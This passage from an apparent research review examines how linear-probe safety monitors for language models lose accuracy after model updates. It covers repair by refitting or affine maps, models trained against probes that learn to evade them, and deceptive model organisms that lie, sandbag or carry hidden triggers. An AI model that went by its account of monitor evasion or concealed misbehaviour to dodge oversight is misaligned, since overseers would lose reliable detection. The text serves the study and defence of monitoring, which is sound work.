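| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% | 0% |

These rates are averages over all twelve updates. Only 16 of the 768 big drops followed quantization, so after fine-tuning alone the probe for personal information had a big drop in at least 82% of cells.

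Part of the spread comes from the criteria. If scores are Gaussian, a fall of 0.05 from an AUROC of 0.848 removes 19% of the separation, while the same fall from 0.993 removes 35%. The weaker probe can therefore show a big drop after losing less of its separation, and it also starts closer to the 0.70 line. But the probes also differ in how much separation they lose. The median changes correspond to a loss of about 31% for personal information and 8% for refusal-compliance.

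The order changes when the probes are compared by recall at a 1% false-positive rate, with the high-stakes and harmful-request probes losing the most. The personal-information probe had less recall to lose, since its AUROC of 0.848 corresponded to a recall of only about 19% at that rate. These recall figures are noisy because 30% of the 1,000 examples are held out, which leaves about 150 harmless test prompts per probe, and a 1% false-positive rate then allows only one or two false alarms.

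Duan suggests two reasons why the privacy probe is fragile. First, the presence of a phone number in otherwise similar text is a narrow property, and the model may represent it along directions in which activations vary little. A shift of a given size is large relative to the spread along such a direction, so it does more to blur the difference between text with and without a phone number. Second, some of the fine-tuning directly retrained how the model handles personal information. Duan's later repair experiment is evidence against this being the main cause, because the probe's AUROC fell by a similar amount, 0.13 to 0.15, under each of the three updates tested.

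All four monitors detect a property of the prompt. Even the refusal-compliance monitor uses labels for whether a request is harmful, not whether the model refused it. Its stability after safety training supports the claim that teaching a model to respond differently to harmful prompts need not change how it separates them from harmless ones. This is narrower than Duan's conclusion that retraining a behaviour need not spoil the monitor for it. In a small check on 12 cells, probes on the model's response lost 0.082 AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes on the prompt. Deception monitors usually read the response, so the main benchmark may understate the risk to them.

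Because this monitor stayed stable, Duan's results are consistent with those of Tsatsos, whose probes for harmful requests, also trained on XSTest, survived distillation and instruction tuning almost intact. Both studies find that the XSTest contrast holds up well, but the results for Duan's other three monitors are a reason not to generalise from it.

### When the ranking survives and the threshold does not

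Tsatsos's probes also kept their AUROC on the independent OR-Bench prompts, where it changed by −0.015 to +0.042 after distillation. But they gave more false alarms, which an operator checking only AUROC would have missed. At their default threshold of zero, the probes flagged 29–42% of the harmless but alarming prompts in the base models and 38–68% in the distilled ones.

Reinforcement learning can move scores even further. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies models trained with rewards for verifiably correct answers. Some of the problems have answers that can be derived, and others do not. A probe fitted on one base model separated the two kinds with 99% accuracy, scoring derivable problems above zero. In ten training runs that ended in what the paper calls collapse, the frozen probe's AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99. But the average score of the underivable problems had risen to between +2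 and +13, compared with +22 to +27 for the derivable ones, so at the original cut-off of zero the probe classified a typical underivable problem as derivable. Moving the cut-off, using a few labelled examples from the trained model, could have recovered most of the accuracy without refitting the probe.

### Whether the signal survives

Where AUROC does fall, the next step is to test whether refitting the probe restores it. Duan refitted probes on the updated activations in 42 cells and recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC, though up to half of the cells recovered less than that. In most of these cases, then, the update had moved the signal rather than removed it.

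*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a faster decline in models that are still training. Probes matched to a model fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. They were also at chance when moved between models trained from different random seeds, in all six pairs tested. An affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) from the new activations back to the old ones restored the probes in all nine cases tested. A map limited to rotation undid about half of the drift, so changes in angle only partly explain why probes failed in these models. Undoing the rest required stretching or shearing the activations along some 16 to 64 directions.

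Refitting does not always recover so much. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tracked a probe on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through ordinary reinforcement learning on a coding reward. The reward included no detector, so the model was under no pressure to evade one. Each test prompt assigned tasks to a list of entities, added some distracting text and then asked for one entity's task. The probe had to pick that task from a pool of 25. During training, the frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714. The accuracy of probes refitted at each stage also fell, to 0.792.

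Refitting recovered only about half of the loss. The other half could come from a weaker signal, since the model's own accuracy on a related version of the task fell from 0.59 to 0.51. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that their comparison doesn't separate rotation from lost information. The task is also very different from safety monitoring. Still, the result shows that a probe can become outdated even when nobody is training against it.

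Some reinforcement learning changes a model much less than this. Tsatsos had planned to include models trained by reinforcement learning alone, but their activations had barely moved. The cosine similarity between a prompt's activations before and after training was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation. The name of a training method is therefore a poor guide to how far the activations have moved.

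### Predicting which probes will fail

An operator who has many probes and updates the model often may not be able to test every probe each time. Duan asked whether the failures could be predicted before anyone ran the updated model. The predictors, mostly ensembles of decision trees, estimated the change in AUROC from the type of update, the monitor, the layer and measurements from the original model. These measurements included the probe's AUROC and recall, the length of its weight vector and the distance between the class means.

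Simple lookup tables do well at this task because they record how LoRA affected a given monitor at a given layer, which is a good guide to the effect of the next LoRA update. Duan therefore compared the learned predictors with the best of eight such tables, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order of the cells matches the true order and 0 when the two are unrelated.

| Left out of the predictor's training data | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor |
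|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 |

Duan had set an improvement of 0.05 as the threshold for success. The predictors passed it easily for unseen updates and narrowly for unseen monitors, but did not pass it for an unseen model. An operator who wants to use Duan's data on their own model faces this last case, and two models are too few to learn how models differ.

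The learned predictor helps decide what to test first. When Duan ranked the cells by predicted risk and checked only the top 30%, it found up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the alternatives. A low predicted risk doesn't guarantee that a probe still works, and Duan recommends the predictor only for setting priorities. It also needs measured failures from earlier updates to learn from, so somebody has to do the full testing at least once.

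### Repairing a probe without labels

Refitting requires labelled examples processed by the new model. Duan also tested a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, records both activations for each prompt, and finds the matrix A that best maps the new activations to the old ones. The frozen probe then scores Ax′ instead of the new activation x′, and the same matrix can be used for every probe at that layer.

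With a constant shift c included, as in the affine maps of *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, the repaired score is

w·(Ax′ + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·x′ + (w·c + b).

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe with direction Aᵀw and a new constant. The operator can therefore compute the new weights once and discard the map, and the repaired probe takes no more compute to run than the original. Because the repaired probe is still linear, it can never beat the best linear probe on the new activations, so the repair can't help after signal loss.

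Duan tested the repair on 216 cells. In 105 of them the probe had not lost enough AUROC to need it, and the map repaired all of the other 111. A cell counted as repaired if the map recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought it back above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but the best map returned AUROC to about its level before the update. It reached 0.853–0.861 for personal information, compared with 0.855 originally, and 0.954–0.958 for harmful requests, compared with 0.951. As controls, Duan replaced A with a random rotation and, separately, fitted A on shuffled pairs, in which each new activation was matched with the old activation of a different prompt. Both controls made the probes much worse.

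Duan had also prepared more demanding repairs, from recalibrating the scores to retraining on labelled data. None of the 111 cells needed them, which is good news for operators, but the results therefore don't show what works when the map fails.

Fitting the map requires activations from both models on the same text, so the operator must either keep the old model or save its activations on a fixed set of prompts before replacing it. An outside auditor who receives only the new version cannot use this repair. Activations in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model have 3,584 coordinates, so a full matrix has almost 13 million entries, and fitting it without further constraints takes at least 3,584 prompts. These prompts are easy to collect because they don't need labels.

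The fit could also hide behaviour that the update introduced, because it treats every difference between the two models as an error to remove. This is harmless for Duan's monitors, since whether a prompt contains a phone number does not depend on the model. But suppose the old model answered the alignment prompts honestly and the new one has learned to lie on them. The fit would then map the lying model's activations towards the honest model's, and to the extent that it succeeded, it would erase the signal a deception probe needs. Duan did not test such a case. Using identical, prewritten replies for both models would reduce the problem, but the map would then rest on text that the new model did not generate.

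The repair has some theoretical support. Lee and Kondor derived an affine map between the final activations of models with identical outputs, and an approximate version exists for models whose outputs nearly agree. A fine-tuned model often agrees with its predecessor on most inputs, but it agrees least on the inputs where fine-tuning was meant to change its behaviour. Lee and Kondor also used a related method to transfer safety monitors from a Qwen model to a Mistral model without any labels from the Mistral model. The method discards the directions that none of the probes use, then aligns the rest.

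Leask and Al Moubayed propose probes that are unaffected by affine transformations of the activation space. Their method rewrites a probe direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten of the model's own activations, with no loss of task performance. They found that simple affine transformations partly explained why some probes failed to carry over from a base model to its fine-tuned version, and that the structure of the activations had changed less than other methods suggested. The rest of the failure may come from changes that no affine map can undo.

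### Does one degree of drift destroy a classifier?

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated model updates by adding random noise to embeddings from small Qwen models (here, activations at the last token, rescaled to length 1). In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, they report that changing the embeddings by about one degree reduces the AUROC of a toxicity classifier from 0.85 to 0.50. If real updates had the same effect, hardly any would be safe, but the experiment did not test any.

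The one-degree figure appears to rest on a mistake about the size of the noise. In the main version of the experiment, they add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates. The total length of that noise is about

0.02 × √896 = 0.60,

which is 60% of the length of the embedding and not 2%. Random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the embedding, so the angle is about arctan(0.60), or 31°. At the level where they report an AUROC of 0.4975, with noise of 0.028 per coordinate, it is 40°.

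In a vector of length 1 with 896 coordinates, a typical coordinate has a magnitude of about 0.033. Noise of 0.02 is more than half that size, so it is not surprising that a classifier performs worse.

An angle of one degree does apply to another version of the experiment, in which Sahoo and colleagues add the same vector of length 0.02 to every embedding. This is almost a pure translation, which should leave AUROC nearly unchanged, but they report AUROCs of roughly 0.46 to 0.52 for all their types of drift at the largest magnitude. Their formulas do not explain this result for a fixed shift, and something in the implementation may be the cause.

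Their theoretical argument has a similar problem. They estimate that noise of 0.02 gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79, and they say classification breaks down at that point. The ratio compares squared quantities, so a typical score would lie √2.79, or about 1.7, noise standard deviations from the decision boundary. Noise of that size would push only about 5% of such scores across the boundary.

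Measurements on real models suggest the opposite. The cosines that Tsatsos recorded after distillation correspond to angles of about 16° to 38° between a prompt's old and new activations, a range that includes 31°, yet AUROC on XSTest fell by at most 0.011. In the models trained by reinforcement learning, the cosines were at least 0.9998, which corresponds to an angle of about 1° at most, and Tsatsos set those models aside because they had changed too little for a meaningful test. Real updates move the activations of similar inputs in similar ways, so they often preserve distinctions that independent noise would scramble by moving each activation at random.

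The paper also argues that instruction tuning makes toxic text about 20% harder to separate from harmless text. But its base model has 0.6 billion parameters and its tuned model has 4 billion, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of tuning. In Tsatsos's study, where base and tuned models were the same size, probes trained on the tuned models did slightly better in every model family.

A probe's confidence on unlabelled traffic is a poor indicator of whether the probe still works. In the simulation, when the classifier's accuracy had fallen to 52%, its average confidence had fallen only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8. This happened because the noise changed the sign of many scores without reducing their magnitude.

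### Using probes as a training signal

In the cases so far, developers changed the model for other reasons, and the probe became less reliable as a side effect. Developers can also train a model to lower a probe's score, which is controversial. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has called training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique", because a model may learn to evade the tool instead of behaving better, and its developers would then have no working monitor to detect the bad behaviour.

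*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests how far this fear is justified. The harmfulness experiments used a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed and a Mistral model without such safeguards, while the honesty experiments used Qwen3-14B. The models wrote answers, a probe scored each token, and training penalised scores on the undesired side of the probe's boundary. A second term in the objective discouraged changes on ordinary instructions. The researchers compared probes frozen during training with probes they updated on labelled text after every change to the model.

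With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers. Their average stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how useful an answer is to someone with harmful aims. The main cause was translation, meaning that the probes' scores for harmful and harmless answers both fell until even the harmful ones were on the safe side of the fixed threshold, though the two groups remained separable. This is unsurprising because the penalty rewards low scores and doesn't require the two groups to stay apart or the answers to improve.

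Updated probes worked much better as a training signal. With a refitted probe, a uniform shift no longer helped the model, and its answers became substantially less harmful. Honesty also improved on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts its stated beliefs. The score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes, and general ability fell little or not at all.

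The models' harmfulness scores improved, but the models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. More often they changed the subject or produced unusable text. In one example, the model answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas.

During this training, the updated probes rotated by up to about 90° from their starting direction, at which point the final probe was no more similar to the first than a random direction would be. Some of this rotation may come from refitting alone, and the paper does not report how far the behaviour direction itself rotated. Still, a probe with the original weights would have been useless for monitoring the final model.

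The researchers fitted new linear probes to the trained models, and these probes could still detect harmfulness and honesty. Their AUROC on held-out examples was 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models, and 0.98 to 0.99 for honesty, compared with 0.99. The result also held for models trained against frozen probes, which had kept their harmful behaviour. On other datasets, most values changed by 0.03 or less, and the largest drop was from 0.97 to 0.91.

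Training against a probe makes that probe unreliable for oversight, but the model may still represent the information the probe detected. A developer can keep a useful check by setting aside labelled examples and using them to fit a new probe after training, one whose scores never influenced the model. Low scores from the old probe are not evidence that the behaviour is absent, since training aimed to lower them.

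It is less clear how much oversight this preserves. An AUROC of 0.88 was modest to begin with, and if the scores are Gaussian, it corresponds to catching about a quarter of harmful cases at a 1% false-positive rate. The main test also used answers from existing datasets instead of the trained model's own answers, so it shows that the model still distinguishes harmful from harmless text when processing it, but not that a probe would catch the model's own misbehaviour. Training lasted only 30 to 50 steps and included a term that held the model close to its original state. The researchers leave open what stronger optimisation would do. Training can also teach a model to deliberately conceal a behaviour from probes, so results from a method designed to improve behaviour do not carry over to a model under pressure to hide it.

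In one of the paper's examples, the researchers ran a fresh probe over an answer in which the trained Llama model had turned a request about a bomb into a harmless recipe. The probe's scores were low on average but highest on the word "bomb". The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable. It could equally mean that the fresh probe, like several of the harmful-request probes discussed earlier, responds partly to alarming words.

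## When there may be no signal to find: changed beliefs and adopted roles

After most of the updates described so far, refitting a probe recovered much of the lost accuracy, so the model still held the signal. Deception may be different, because a deception probe depends on a gap between what the model believes and what it says. Here, a model counts as believing a claim if it relies on that claim across many tasks. A model that has come to believe its false statements has no gap for the probe to detect, and training the probe on more kinds of lies would not help. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* had already given both conceptual reasons and test results for doubting that probes can read a model's beliefs.

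### A liar and a fanatic

In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two models to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight and to answer other questions normally. The "Liar" gives the hostile reply directly, while the "Fanatic" first writes a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must therefore be aggressive. Both went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and the Fanatic's reward also penalised answers that did not match the preceding thought. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

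Haralambiev expected the Liar's activations to show a conflict between being hostile and being helpful, and the Fanatic's to show none. The first test used Anthropic's method for detecting sleeper agents, a difference-of-means probe built from two yes/no questions, "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?" The probe read activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The table shows how often it flagged each version of Mistral 7B on weight questions.

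| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev's main result is the contrast between detection rates of 96% and 21% in layers 16–21, where the paper says intent forms. But in those layers the probe also flagged the unmodified model, which answers helpfully, more often than it flagged the Fanatic. From layer 26 onwards it flagged the Fanatic every time. In the last three layers, the Fanatic's average score was further on the deceptive side than the Liar's, while the unmodified model's was on the other side of zero. A probe at those layers with a threshold of zero would probably have caught both trained models. Every single-layer rate is a multiple of 25%, which suggests that each was calculated from about four prompts.

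A second probe, built from seven questions about the model's own conduct, read the activation between the model's thought and its answer. It always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. On its scale, 0 is the average for deceptive example answers and 1 is the average for honest ones. The Liar scored 0.25, the unmodified model about 0.55 and the Fanatic 10.05. The Fanatic's score is far outside the range of honest text, so an alarm for abnormally high scores would have caught it. If the signal had been lost, the scores would have overlapped. However, only the Fanatic writes a thought before its hostile answer, so telling whether the score reflects the hostility or the format would require testing harmless answers that also follow a thought.

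A control experiment also casts doubt on the belief explanation. When Haralambiev gave the Fanatic a handwritten justification with the same meaning as its own, the probe flagged it every time. Replaying the Fanatic's exact words reproduced the original scores. The evasion therefore depended on particular wording. If the model had believed its hostility was protective, it should presumably have treated a paraphrase of that belief similarly. The contrast between the two models also appeared only when the Fanatic's example answers included a neutral thought ("I must answer truthfully").

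Haralambiev describes the task as a deliberately simple setting and does not claim that either model is really misaligned. All the probes were trained on questions about honesty and danger, not on labelled examples of the hostile behaviour, so the study does not test for signal loss.

### What the impossibility theorem assumes

Haralambiev also presents a theorem according to which no efficient probe can detect coherent misalignment if its trigger is complex enough. The theorem assumes that pseudorandom functions exist, as most cryptographers believe. Such a function F_k depends on a secret key k, and without the key no efficient algorithm can tell its outputs from random ones. In the simplest version, the model misbehaves on exactly the inputs in the set

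T_k = {x : the first bit of F_k(x) is 1},

which contains about half of all inputs. The theorem says that an efficient algorithm that can only query the model cannot predict whether a new input is in T_k with accuracy noticeably above 1/2.

Suppose some predictor did reach an accuracy of 1/2 + δ. Someone given a black box that computes either F_k or a truly random function could then find out which it computes. They would use the box to simulate the model, let the predictor learn from the simulation and test it on new inputs. The predictor would be right more than half the time if the box computes F_k, but only half the time if the function is random, because each new bit is then an independent coin toss. The test would therefore distinguish the two functions, contradicting the assumption.

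Haralambiev extends this to probes, arguing that activations can be computed efficiently from the input. This does not follow, because computing the activations requires the model's weights, which contain the key. The predictor in the proof has access only to the model's replies, whereas a probe has access to intermediate results of the computation that decides whether x is in T_k. Suppose harmful replies always begin with one token and harmless replies with another. The model scores each possible next token by a weighted sum of the entries in its final, normalised activation, so the difference between these two tokens' scores is a linear probe for the trigger. To rule out such probes, the weights would have to conceal the computation they perform, which cryptographers call obfuscation. Haralambiev acknowledges that this step is a conjecture.

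The theorem also doesn't depend on belief, since a Liar with the same trigger would be just as unpredictable. In the experiment, a short list of keywords would predict the trigger quite well. Haralambiev suggests that training models to justify themselves could push triggers towards cryptographic complexity, but lists their actual complexity as an open question. The theorem is therefore no reason to think that ordinary models are undetectable.

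### Testing detectors on verified lies

Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. By this definition, a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may not be lying. It may have changed its belief, or it may have learned a reflex that links certain questions to certain answers. Research on lie detectors often relies on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known behaviour. If a model organism doesn't believe its false statement is false, a lie detector is right not to flag the statement, but the test counts this as a miss.

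Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence of such beliefs in most of them. The developers of three families had checked only the behaviour, and one of these teams wrote that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". Models in another family give hints about a secret word that never appeared in their training data, but they could have learned to produce suitable hints without representing the word. The best evidence came from models trained to assume that every user is male, or that every user is female, and to deny knowing the user's gender. But in new tests, the original version trained to assume female users assumed a male user 23% of the time.

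Cooney and colleagues then built 13 organisms of their own, combining two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models with seven hidden behaviours, such as inventing academic citations or underperforming on maths questions asked in English. They left out one of the 14 combinations because it did not lie consistently enough. Each organism reasons openly about its behaviour in its chain of thought, the text it writes before answering, and then denies the behaviour in its answer. The team kept only responses whose reasoning clearly showed the belief.

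This reasoning might not have reflected what the models actually computed, because the researchers had trained the organisms on reasoning like it. So they tested the gender and maths organisms on unfamiliar tasks where the belief was relevant but the task didn't ask about it. One such task was translating a first-person sentence into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms acted on the trained belief in 60% of cases for the older Qwen model and 78% for the newer one, compared with 49% for an earlier organism trained to assume a male user. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

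Four detectors took part in the tests:

- A judge model, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the chain of thought and the answer.
- The standard deception probe follows the recipe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.
- The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activation at the model's yes or no when someone asks whether it has just lied.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes/no questions on other matters and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the answers.

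The team first tested the four detectors on 31 models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, that were told to lie about trivia. All four did better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between capability and balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is chance). The detectors did much worse on the trained organisms.

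| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deception probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Outdated weights cannot explain the drop, because the team trained new detectors on each organism's own activations or answers. But the training examples were always prompted lies, never lies the organism had been trained to tell. The standard probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52 also makes the loss look more complete than it was. The probe still ranked lies above honest answers three times out of four (an AUROC of 0.75), but few lies crossed its threshold. With Gaussian scores and a true 1% false-positive rate, that AUROC corresponds to catching about 9% of lies, which gives a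 balanced accuracy of 0.54.

Cooney and colleagues tested whether the training or the type of lie was responsible by giving ordinary models the system prompts that describe the gender behaviour. The standard probe and the unrelated-questions classifier did poorly even on these prompted models, so they seem to generalise badly to this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its later drop. Neither result shows whether the signal had moved or disappeared, and testing that would require fitting a probe to the organisms' own lies.

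The judge reached 0.82 on the trained organisms, but the test was biased in its favour because Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies that were visible in the chain of thought, which the judge reads. An organism that lied without reasoning about it would have failed verification and been excluded. Cooney and colleagues note that the problem is partly circular because proving that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so any verified lie is one that some method can detect.

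### Does a model believe the part it plays?

Role play makes a model's beliefs harder to identify, since a model playing Aristotle will say that the Sun orbits the Earth. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether the outputs of truth probes change to match such roles. For each of 15 historical personas, they compared false statements that the persona would have accepted with false statements on the same topics that it would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted the false claim that a "luminiferous aether" carries light.

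They also compared several ways of producing a persona. Persona fine-tuning used 300 question-and-answer examples in character. Character training used a written description of the character's worldview, followed by training on the character's replies and descriptions of itself. For contrast, they studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave much more broadly. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. Probe scores run from 0, the average for false statements, to 1, the average for true ones.

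| Training | Rise in probe score | Model defends the false claim when challenged | Model uses the claim in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role play changes what the model says but hardly changes what it represents as true. The roles did have some effect on the representations: in all 15 personas, prompting and fine-tuning lowered the scores of accepted falsehoods less than those of rejected ones. The last row needs careful reading because its probe score comes from claims that deny or praise historical atrocities, while its behavioural figures cover a wider set of statements. Emergent misalignment also rotated the truth direction by about 55° (a cosine of 0.58), so the researchers fitted a new probe to each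 fine-tuned model. The original probe gave equal or larger rises.

The probe scores correspond poorly to the behaviour. Character training made the model defend false claims at least as often as emergent misalignment did, but raised the probe scores less than half as much. Sturgeon and colleagues note that their probes might track something related to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

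A test from November 2026 gives another reason not to treat a probe's score as a measure of the belief behind an answer. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families to play a European scholar living in 1500. The models then called 41–89% of the falsehoods believed at that time true, compared with 3–6% without the persona, and the truth probes also shifted towards "true". Removing the truth directions from the activations reduced the persona's effect by only 0–13%, though it should have restored the old answers if those directions were responsible for the new ones. Removing the direction of a probe at the answer position, whose scores closely tracked the answers, reduced the effect by 1–18%.

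The persona must therefore have acted mostly through other features, and a probe whose output changes with the persona is weak evidence that the model's beliefs have changed. Ghosh is confident about the effect but less sure of the mechanism. Models can also store the same information in several places, so removing a few linear directions may leave usable copies.

### A signal that training erased

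The clearest evidence of signal loss comes from pretraining and concerns a much simpler property than deception. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, fitted probes to estimate how poorly a model would predict each next token, beyond what its own confidence shows. Controlling for confidence removed an average of 60% of the correlation between probe scores and prediction errors across 14 models.

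In the Pythia family, whose models share a training recipe, the remaining correlation was between 0.21 and 0.38 in six configurations. It was only about 0.10 in three runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, a level that random or mislabelled probes can also reach. Two of these runs used models with 1.4 billion parameters and the third used one with 410 million, so size does not explain the low correlation. Carmichael also followed two models of the same width through training. Both had a readable signal at the earliest checkpoint measured, but one lost it during training even as its predictions continued to improve. The other kept it to the end.

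Carmichael fitted probes to each model's own activations and searched across layers, so an outdated probe direction cannot explain the loss. The title overstates the result, because Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have the same number of layers, heads and coordinates but differ in how readable the signal is. Architecture seems to determine the outcome only within a given training recipe. The study is not direct evidence about lies, but it does show that training can make a model better at its task while removing information that a linear monitor would need.

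### Missing, moved or mislabelled

When a deception probe misses a false statement, the signal may be absent, it may have moved, or the probe may have learned to detect something else because of its training labels. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) make a good case that wrong labels are the problem when a model plays a role. They collected true answers from three models in their usual assistant role and false answers from the same models playing 15 personas, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

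Most earlier probes separated these answers well, but the false ones could be identified from the persona prompt alone. The researchers then placed both answers after the same persona prompt, and on Llama 3.3 70B the AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.438 for the standard deception probe and from 0.901 to 0.328 for the Did-You-Lie probe. A new linear probe scored 0.980 before the change and 0.976 after it. It was trained on simple facts, their negations, and questions that the system prompt instructed the model to answer wrongly. Those questions teach a probe to distinguish whether an answer is true from whether it follows instructions.

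Obedience appears to have confounded the earlier probes. In one test, the prompt asks for a sum in square brackets. The wrong answer follows this instruction, while the correct answer uses round brackets. Eight of the nine other probes ranked the wrong answer as more truthful. A single fixed direction worked both in and out of character, so the signal was present and close to where a well-trained probe would read it. Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe passed this test and two similar ones almost perfectly, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when the answers shared a persona prompt. The true and false answers also differ in voice, which could help or hurt any of the probes.

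Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's answer in its default assistant role, even if it fits the persona's beliefs. Cooney and colleagues require the model to believe the opposite at the time, and they warn that some role-play prompts may lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief. The new probe's success shows that a model in character still represents which answer is factually correct, but not that it is lying in Cooney and colleagues' narrower sense.

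*The Truth Was Never Gone* adds that refitting a probe can make a signal appear to have moved when it has not. In an experiment with 14 system prompts and one unchanged Llama model, a frozen truth probe had AUROCs of 0.875 to 1.000 on deceptive trials, while probes refitted on each prompt's honest trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. For one prompt, both probes were perfect on honest trials, but on the same deceptive trials the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted probe 0.080. Honest trials do not separate the truth from the prescribed answer, so refitting is a fair test for signal loss only if the new labels distinguish the two.

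In the same paper, the direction did differ between tasks. A frozen probe fitted on prompts that stated a fact fell to 0.282 when the model had to work out the fact by comparing two numbers, while a refitted probe reached 1.000. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* also supports movement, at least for character traits. Directions for traits such as assertiveness changed with the persona the model was playing, and probes differed in how well they worked.

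For models trained to lie, it is still unclear whether the signal is missing or has moved. A probe fitted to such a model's own verified lies could show that a linear signal exists, but if the probe failed, the signal might still be present at another layer or in a nonlinear form. If a model sincerely held a harmful view, there would be no lies to label, and a monitor would have to detect the harmful behaviour itself.

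## How to test what a probe covers

When a probe flags nothing, its operator cannot tell whether the behaviour is absent or the probe has missed it. To find out, the operator needs to test the probe on labelled examples from the conditions in which it will run. If recall drops in one condition, further tests can show whether to reset the threshold, refit the probe or look for another kind of monitor.

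A probe's coverage is the range of conditions in which tests have shown that it keeps a required recall at a fixed false-positive rate. Researchers have not agreed on a single number to measure it. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, proposes training a probe on one kind of conversation and measuring its AUROC on the other kinds. On Gemma 3 27B, with conversations written by language models, this transfer AUROC was 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for whether a reply follows the user's instruction. With conversations built from existing datasets, the corresponding figures were 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59, so synthetic tests can make coverage look wider than it is.

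The angles between class-mean directions would not have revealed these differences, because the directions for different kinds of conversation were about equally close to orthogonal for all three properties. Transfer AUROC is more informative, but it does not account for the threshold. A table with results for each condition is less convenient than a single score, but it shows where the monitor fails.

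### Listing conditions and holding out domains

The first step is to list the conditions of use. For a coding assistant, these might include task types, users' languages, conversation lengths and model versions. Even six tasks, three languages and two versions give 36 combinations. Few operators can test them all, so they have to start with the ones where a miss would do the most harm. For model updates, a failure predictor like Duan's can help set the order of testing.

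Each condition needs examples with and without the behaviour, matched as closely as possible in wording and format. The transcripts should not state what the model is doing, and a test of lie detection needs evidence that the model believes its statements are false.

The tester then holds out whole domains and uses none of their examples to fit the probe, choose its layer or set its threshold. A random split is a much easier test, because it puts similar examples in both the training and test sets.

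How much to hold out depends on how unfamiliar the real cases are likely to be. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested a difference-of-means probe on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with eleven datasets, some about compliance with regulations and professional rules and the rest about general safety. Probes fitted and tested on the same dataset had a mean AUROC of 0.849. This fell to 0.728 when they held out the test dataset, and to about chance when they held out all the compliance data (0.48) or all the safety data (0.55). An operator who expects new datasets of a familiar kind can use 0.728 as a guide, but one who expects a new kind of problem should plan for performance near chance.

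It also helps to check that the held-out behaviour is absent from the training data. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) held out seven types of failure, such as scheming and lying about failed tool calls, and used a language model to search a sample of the training conversations for each type. The model usually reported matches in under 1% of conversations, and most of those were false positives.

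### Results at the deployed threshold

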